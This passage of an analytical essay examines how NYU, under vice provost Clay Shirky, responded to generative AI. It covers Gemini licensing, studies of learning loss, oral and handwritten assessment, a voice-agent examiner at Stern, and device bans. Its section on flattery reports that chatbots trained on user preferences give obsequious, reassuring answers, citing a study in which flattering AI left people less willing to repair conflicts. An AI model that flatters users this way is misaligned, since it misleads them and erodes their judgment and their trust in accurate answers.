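Shirky's remark may be right about NYU's own negotiations, but by October 2025 other universities had more choice. NBC Boston reported in April 2025 that Anthropic had secured university-wide agreements for its chatbot Claude with Northeastern University, Champlain College and the London School of Economics. Syracuse University gave Claude to more than 30,000 students, faculty and staff that September, according to its *A True Partnership*. In June the University of Kentucky (2025) described its Microsoft Copilot license, which full-time faculty and staff could buy individually, as FERPA-compliant. NYU also offers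 Copilot, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Shirky's remark. He may have meant general chatbots for the whole university, or companies willing to accept NYU's terms.

Other universities also found Google the easiest choice. Brunetti's *USD Adopts Google AI Products for Campus Use* reports that the University of San Diego approved only Google's AI platforms for institutional data and supplied them through its existing Google license. Still, NYU did not have to stay with one main supplier. Stanford University IT's *New AI Tools for Stanford Arrive June 30* announced a pilot of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude running through August 2027. By contrast, NYU's April 2026 list had no university-wide chatbot from OpenAI or Anthropic.

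Depending on Google carries some risk. Pace University tells its users that Google provides Gemini and NotebookLM (since renamed Gemini Notebook) at no cost but can revoke access at any time. If NYU's contract has a similar clause, instructors who build courses around these tools may have to redesign those courses at short notice.

### Does supplying chatbots encourage the wrong use?

In the interview where he defended the licenses, Shirky called learning loss a bigger problem than cheating. He worried that students would focus on finished work and forget that the point of an assignment was the experience of doing it. NYU supplies software that can produce that work, and students could reasonably take the license as approval to use it that way.

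The provost's office would answer that every student already had free access to a chatbot. Withdrawing Gemini would send many of them back to services with weaker privacy terms, and would probably not make them write their own essays. That is a good reason to keep the license but a weaker reason to promote the tools. At the NotebookLM symposium, where Shirky gave a talk on extracting data from PDFs, Evgeniya Efremova of NYU Shanghai described a "concerning" change in how students read with AI: they were exploring interpretations less and looking more for confirmation. Her session was about using NotebookLM to counter this, so she evidently thought teaching could help. NYU does not seem to have published figures showing whether students relied on AI more after it supplied the tools.

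How a university supplies a chatbot may matter as much as whether it supplies one. NYU's public health school says Gemini at NYU is not built into Google Docs or Gmail, so students have to leave an essay to consult it. UCLA put Gemini inside Docs, Slides and Sheets on September 23, 2026. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA expands student AI tool access, prompting responsible use, learning concerns* (2026) reports that some students and professors were concerned. If NYU made the same change, its instructors would have a harder time asking students to draft without AI.

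Google also gave NYU's libraries and IT department a grant for AI literacy in fall 2025, according to NYU's *GenAI Literacy TeachOuts*. The grant supported five groups of Arts & Science faculty, in the sciences, social sciences, humanities, writing, and languages and translation. Each group discussed AI in its field and proposed teaching resources, which NYU staff would develop with the grant. NYU scheduled a 75-minute online session for each group in the last week of January 2026.

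NYU's description of its grant does not give the amount. In January 2026, Columbia University announced that Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, had given more than $1 million to Empire AI, a New York consortium of 11 academic institutions (Columbia University, 2026). NYU's grant has a similar name and may be connected, but neither university says so.

Google has an interest in students and professors learning AI on its products, and Shirky openly said that companies came to universities looking for users. Professors ran the discussions and raised their own concerns, so the grant doesn't appear to have paid for a sales campaign. But NYU's summer 2025 course for instructors offered practice on Gemini and NotebookLM, and with one main supplier, general AI training can easily become training in Google's software.

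NYU began funding its own experiments in 2026. In May, NYU's new AI institute and the office of its vice provost for AI invited faculty to apply for grants of up to $20,000, with priority for science and technology courses. Projects must comply with FERPA, and NYU will pay for outside AI models only if applicants can justify the need. Applicants must also explain how they will evaluate the results. Most projects were due to run in classrooms in fall 2026, with reports due in spring 2027, which could give NYU better evidence on whether the tools it supplies help students learn.

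## Why Shirky turned from persuasion to in-person assessment

For about two years after ChatGPT came out, the provost's office relied mostly on persuasion. Shirky explained the reasoning in an April 2025 essay for The Chronicle of Higher Education, starting from Herbert Simon's remark that learning results only from what a student does and thinks. On this view, a history paper matters only for the reading and thinking that go into it, and a student who has ChatGPT write the paper does neither.

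The office therefore advised instructors to explain why effort matters and to encourage good uses of AI, such as asking for feedback on a draft or making a practice quiz. Shirky calls these uses engaged, as opposed to lazy uses, in which AI replaces the student's effort. He expected students to give up lazy uses as they took up engaged ones.

In fall 2024, a philosophy professor at NYU Abu Dhabi told Shirky that he had talked with his students about how AI could interfere with their learning, as the office suggested, and that it hadn't worked. In *Students Hate Them. Universities Need Them*, a New York Times essay, Shirky (2025) called this the moment he knew his approach was failing. Other faculty who had followed the advice told him the same thing that year, some of them in distress. One NYU professor had reworded standard assignments so that current AI would fail at them. His students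 complained that the work was too hard, and one asked for an extension because ChatGPT had been down on the due date.

Students also described a dependence they disliked. One told a colleague of Shirky's that AI made reading easier but was slowly making her brain lose the ability to think critically. In November 2024, someone who appeared to be an NYU senior wrote on Reddit that they couldn't do homework for ten seconds without ChatGPT and would graduate having retained nothing from their major. These students already knew that their AI use was harming them, so another explanation of why effort matters was unlikely to help.

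These stories don't show how often the advice failed, and professors for whom it worked had less reason to tell the vice provost. But the stories were enough for Shirky to correct the theory. In April 2025 he wrote that he and others had made "a collective mistake" by placing lazy and engaged uses on a spectrum. He now saw them as independent options. A student can use AI to prepare for a test in one course and to write a whole paper in another, and learning the first habit does not make her drop the second. Teaching students to use AI well may still be worthwhile, but a university can't count on it to reduce misuse. Shirky admitted that he did not know how to persuade students to avoid harmful uses.

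### What the learning studies show

The best-known study Shirky cited is a 2024 working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They ran a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in fall 2023. In each of four 90-minute math sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practiced problems, then took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had either a basic chatbot resembling ChatGPT or a tutor version with safeguards. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

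| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Basic chatbot | 14 points higher | 5 points lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 36 points higher | No clear difference |

Relative to the classes without AI, the basic chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127%. Teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The most common message to the basic chatbot was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time. But Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a crutch, not its errors. Students with the basic chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than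 they had.

Shirky quoted the result for the basic chatbot but left out the result for the tutor, which shows that careful design can largely prevent the harm, although the tutor did not improve exam scores either. When the study appeared in a journal in 2025, its title had become *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which is a fairer summary. Still, a university can't make students use a tutor that withholds answers when they can easily use other chatbots.

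A later experiment used a task closer to NYU students' work, and its results were more favorable to AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly assigned students to a group that was allowed to use AI or one that was not. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the group that had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3%. A week later, it was still 3.9 points ahead.

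Contractor and Reyes also read the students' chat logs. They classified 61% of AI users as working with the software, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. Students who had AI do the work handed in better essays that day but had no advantage when they wrote without it a week later. Those who combined the two approaches scored higher than the group without AI on both tests.

The 27% are evidence for Shirky's correction, because these students combined engaged and lazy use within a single short assignment. But their results also suggest that some lazy use doesn't necessarily cancel the benefits of engaged use. The comparison is weak, because students chose how to use AI and the 9% are probably fewer than ten people.

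Middlebury's students also worked for a fixed period with a proctor in the room. At home, a student can use AI to finish early. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a June 2026 study of ALEKS, an online math platform, by Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to outsource. By late 2025, college students were spending 27% less time on each word problem, while their time on graphing problems had hardly changed. Among students who had practiced on the platform before a supervised placement test, scores on word problems fell from about 80% to about 60%, but graphing scores did not fall. The researchers could not see whether anyone used AI, but it is hard to think of another cause that would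 affect only the word problems.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) also found, in randomized trials with 1,222 people, that those who had received AI help did worse and gave up more readily once it was taken away. The tasks included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension.

These results most likely mean that AI helps students who spend the time learning and harms those who use it to skip the work. That is a better reason to supervise students than to keep AI away from them.

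### The medieval option

Shirky's earlier advice had relied on students' self-restraint to keep them doing the mental work of writing. In his New York Times essay of August 26, 2025, he proposed supervising that work. *Colleges should go ‘medieval’ on students to beat AI cheating* (Ma, 2025) reports that he wanted universities to move from take-home essays toward work done in real time, including essays handwritten in class in blue books (exam booklets), oral exams and required office hours. He argued that universities needed new ways "to require the work necessary for learning" because AI had made most of the mental effort of writing optional.

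Shirky found a precedent in the medieval university, where books were scarce and teaching was largely oral. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *RETVRN* (2025), he noted that in 1355 the arts faculty at Paris forbade masters to lecture slowly enough for students to copy every word. Oxford and Cambridge did not seriously adopt written exams until the 18th and 19th centuries. Student compositions became common at American colleges only after the colleges began copying German research universities in the 1870s.

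Shirky's history is a good reply to anyone who thinks the take-home essay is essential to a university. It gives less reason to be confident that universities can return to older forms of assessment. By his account, they adopted written work partly because it let them teach more students, and they now have many more to teach.

Two examples from Cornell University show how much staff time in-person assessment can take. *You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam* (Gecker, 2026) describes a biomedical engineering class of 70 in which each student defends written problem sets in 20-minute sessions, several times a semester. One round takes more than 23 hours. The professor, Chris Schaffer, shares the sessions with his teaching assistants, and they have stopped grading the written work. Another Cornell engineering professor gives 180 students a four-minute mock interview each, which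 takes 12 hours in total but leaves little time to find out what each student knows.

Shirky acknowledged that in-person assessment is difficult in classes with hundreds of students, and that timed work may favor people who think quickly over people who think deeply. The economist Joshua Gans opposed the general shift toward in-person assessment, arguing in *Blue books are a bad idea* that supervised exams make each assessment more expensive and encourage cramming material that students soon forget. This objection is awkward for Shirky, whose own essay defined learning as a change in long-term memory. But it applies mainly to a few big exams, and much less to regular office hours or short oral exams throughout the term. Gans would rather use AI to make assessment so cheap that students could repeat it until they had mastered the material.

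Handwritten exams also create problems for students with disabilities. Some can't write by hand for an hour, and others need a laptop to read or write at all. Professors can make exceptions, but Connected Learning Alliance (2015), responding to Shirky's earlier ban on laptops in class, pointed out that exceptions draw unwanted attention to the students who need them. A student typing while everyone else writes in blue books would be just as conspicuous. Oral exams can be hard on shy or anxious students. Carolyn Aslan, who trains Cornell faculty to give them, recommends explaining the format beforehand and starting with easy questions. She has found that quiet students sometimes open up one-on-one.

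The proposal would also reduce how much extended writing students do, because they can't spend weeks revising an argument in a blue book exam. In *Beating AI in the Classroom*, Bell accepted that writing skills would deteriorate but thought that better speaking would partly make up for it.

Professors could avoid much of this loss by keeping the essay and questioning the student about it. Shirky told Washington Square News in October 2025 that in his own classes he used to set the final paper for week 12 and then have every student answer questions about it. He remembered these as some of the best conversations he had ever heard. At the University of Pennsylvania, Emily Hammer pairs papers with oral exams in her seminars. A reader of Shirky's essay in Yale's alumni magazine, who had taught for 40 years, commented that he graded the paper and its defense as one assignment, but that "the numbers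 defeat this mode of teaching very quickly." Essays with a defense are probably the best version of Shirky's proposal and also the most labor-intensive, since someone has to read the paper and then examine the student.

### A voice agent as examiner

Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos, two instructors at NYU Stern, tried to solve the staffing problem with AI in their own project, separate from the provost's office. They had noticed that many students in their course on AI product management handed in good written analyses but could not explain a single decision in them. Their 2026 paper, *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, reports on two groups of undergraduates who took an oral final exam with a voice agent.

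The agent first asks about the student's own project, then about a case from the course, and follows up on the answers. Three AI models from different companies grade the transcript separately, read one another's assessments and revise their scores. One of them then writes the final grade, and a person reviews cases where the models still disagree.

| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students examined | 36 | 37 |
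| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| AI grading cost per exam | $0.29 | $0.96 |
| Found the questions clear | 33% | 78% |
| Said it tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Preferred a written exam | 57% | 53% |
| Preferred an AI oral exam | 13% | 25% |

The percentages come from 30 students in the fall and 32 in the spring. Much of the fall group's frustration had obvious causes. Nearly a third of the agent's questioning turns contained several questions at once. Students called its voice, which was cloned from a professor's conference keynote, aggressive and condescending. It was also supposed to pick cases at random, but chose the same one in six of the first seven exams. For the spring, Ipeirotis and Rizakos wrote code to catch multiple questions and choose the cases, and switched to a calmer voice. The share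 of questioning turns with several questions fell to 11%.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750 for the fall class, compared with $10.30 for AI grading. The AI figure leaves out a $99 monthly voice subscription and the four to eight hours it took to write the exam. For 1,000 students, they expect AI to cost about $3,400, compared with $25,000 for human graders.

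There is less evidence that the grades are right. After each of the three models received the others' assessments, their scores matched completely 74% of the time in the fall, up from 29%, but matching scores can still be wrong. The instructor also graded the fall exams, more generously than the models, but accepted most of their stricter scores after seeing the transcript evidence. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call this check informal and describe their paper as a field report, not a controlled study.

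The Stern exam also differs slightly from what Shirky proposed, because students take it alone at home, recording themselves on a webcam. It tests what they can explain in real time, but without an instructor present. Its effects on access were mixed. Some students with anxiety-related accommodations found it less stressful than their usual exams, while an international student said the hard part was expressing ideas in English under pressure. NYU Stern now offers the system, named Viva, as a hosted tool.

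### What NYU adopted

In March 2026 Shirky told the Associated Press that several kinds of oral assessment were becoming more common at NYU, but he gave no figures. According to Gecker, more faculty were requiring office hours, assigning presentations and calling on students without warning.

NYU's official guidance does not seem to have gone as far as Shirky did. In NYU SPS's *NYU Office of the Provost Generative AI Workshop*, De Angela Duff recommended oral defenses and written exams in 2026, along with peer review, reflective journals, and essays in Google Docs, where the version history shows how a student wrote them. She described one approach in which students start with an AI draft and another in which they write first and use AI later, and she stressed that the choice was the professor's. The office had added Shirky's methods to its recommendations without telling faculty to move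 away from take-home essays, which is consistent with his view that the office should not decide for them.

Washington Square News (2025) reported that on September 8 President Linda Mills announced device-free spaces and events at NYU's New York, Abu Dhabi and Shanghai campuses. She said she wanted to help people connect with one another, and she did not ban devices from classrooms generally. The paper also reported that one course, Authoring Your NYU Story, was gradually replacing laptops with notebooks. One student worried about being without her phone in an emergency. The Nest, which NYU (2026) calls its first designated device-free lounge, has beanbags and board games.

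Shirky had banned devices from his own classes much earlier. In *Why Clay Shirky Banned Laptops, Tablets and Phones from His Classroom* (Shirky, 2014), he explained that he had long left the choice to students, who were adults, then recommended putting devices away, and finally required it. He changed his mind partly because of research in which students did worse on a test if they could see a classmate multitasking on a laptop, and he compared screens to second-hand smoke.

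With AI, Shirky again went from recommending to requiring, but the second-hand smoke argument is weaker in this case because a student who has ChatGPT write her paper at home doesn't distract anyone. The harm to others is more indirect. Jennifer Frederick, who runs Yale's teaching center, told him for his alumni magazine essay that students who use AI to save time put pressure on others to do the same.

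Device bans have a practical use in Shirky's 2025 proposal. Some students had used chatbots to answer when called on in class, so talking to students face to face is not enough if their laptops are open.

### Flattery and difficult conversations

From fall 2025, Shirky's public argument was increasingly about how chatbots affect students' relationships. That October he complained to the student newspaper about chatbots' "endless obsequious glazing," and pointed out that a calculator doesn't praise anyone for typing in seven times eight. In the Yale essay he explained that companies train chatbots partly on which answers people like, and people prefer confident, flattering answers to merely accurate ones. He worried more about students being anxious about their work than about them being lazy, and anxious students would find this reassurance especially appealing.

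Shirky (2026), in *Students Are Skipping the Hardest Part of Growing Up*, a New York Times essay of February 1, used the term "emotional offloading" for using AI to reduce the energy that dealing with people requires. In 2023 a visitor to a friend's class had noticed students typing her questions into ChatGPT and reading out the answers. Shirky first assumed they were saving themselves some thinking, but he now believed they were also avoiding the risk of looking foolish in an unscripted conversation. At the University of Illinois, students caught cheating had used AI to write their apologies. He wrote that emotional offloading worried him more than students using AI to avoid thinking, though in October he had called learning loss the biggest issue.

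There is less evidence for this newer worry. Shirky cited a preprint by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, who found that people who talked to a flattering AI became less willing to repair a conflict, more convinced that they were right, and more trusting of the AI. This is a good reason to worry about asking a chatbot who was right in an argument. It has less bearing on his example of a teenager who used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult talk with a friend because she did not want to sound rude. She was preparing for the conversation, which could well be an engaged use by his own definition. His claim that such habits may weaken social skills in the long run rests mostly on comparisons with calculators and GPS.

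He did not think individuals opting out would solve the problem. He wanted collective action, like the recent bans on phones in classrooms, and suggested moving back toward a more oral culture, including oral exams. Stern's voice agent might not help much with that move. In spring 2026, eight of the students surveyed preferred an AI examiner and six preferred a human one.

### Is there time to adapt?

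In his October 2025 interview, Shirky rejected the idea that change was happening faster than ever. He said the web had taken two decades to sink in fully, and he agreed with the paper "AI as a Normal Technology" that AI was spreading through society in ordinary ways. He said universities should deal with it promptly, but "we don't need to panic." Yet in the Yale essay, at most a few months later, he wrote that in decades of studying technology he had "never seen anything get adopted this quickly." He cited a survey of 16 countries in which five out of six students used AI in their coursework.

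The two statements are compatible if he meant that people take up AI much faster than institutions adapt to it. He made roughly this distinction in the Yale essay, describing AI's integration into university life as relatively slow. But slow adaptation is harder on students than on the university. A student who entered NYU in fall 2022 could have graduated in 2026 after spending more than two years under an approach that Shirky came to think had failed.

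He was not consistent about how alarming the change was, either. In October he told people to stop treating AI as an "unprecedented meteor strike," but in February he wrote that it had been "a meteor strike" on universities' academic integrity frameworks. He also warned in February that if society responded to AI as slowly as it had to smartphones, it would not treat the threat to relationships as a collective problem until the late 2030s. In 2024 he had expected AI to take forty semesters, or until the 2040s, to transform higher education.
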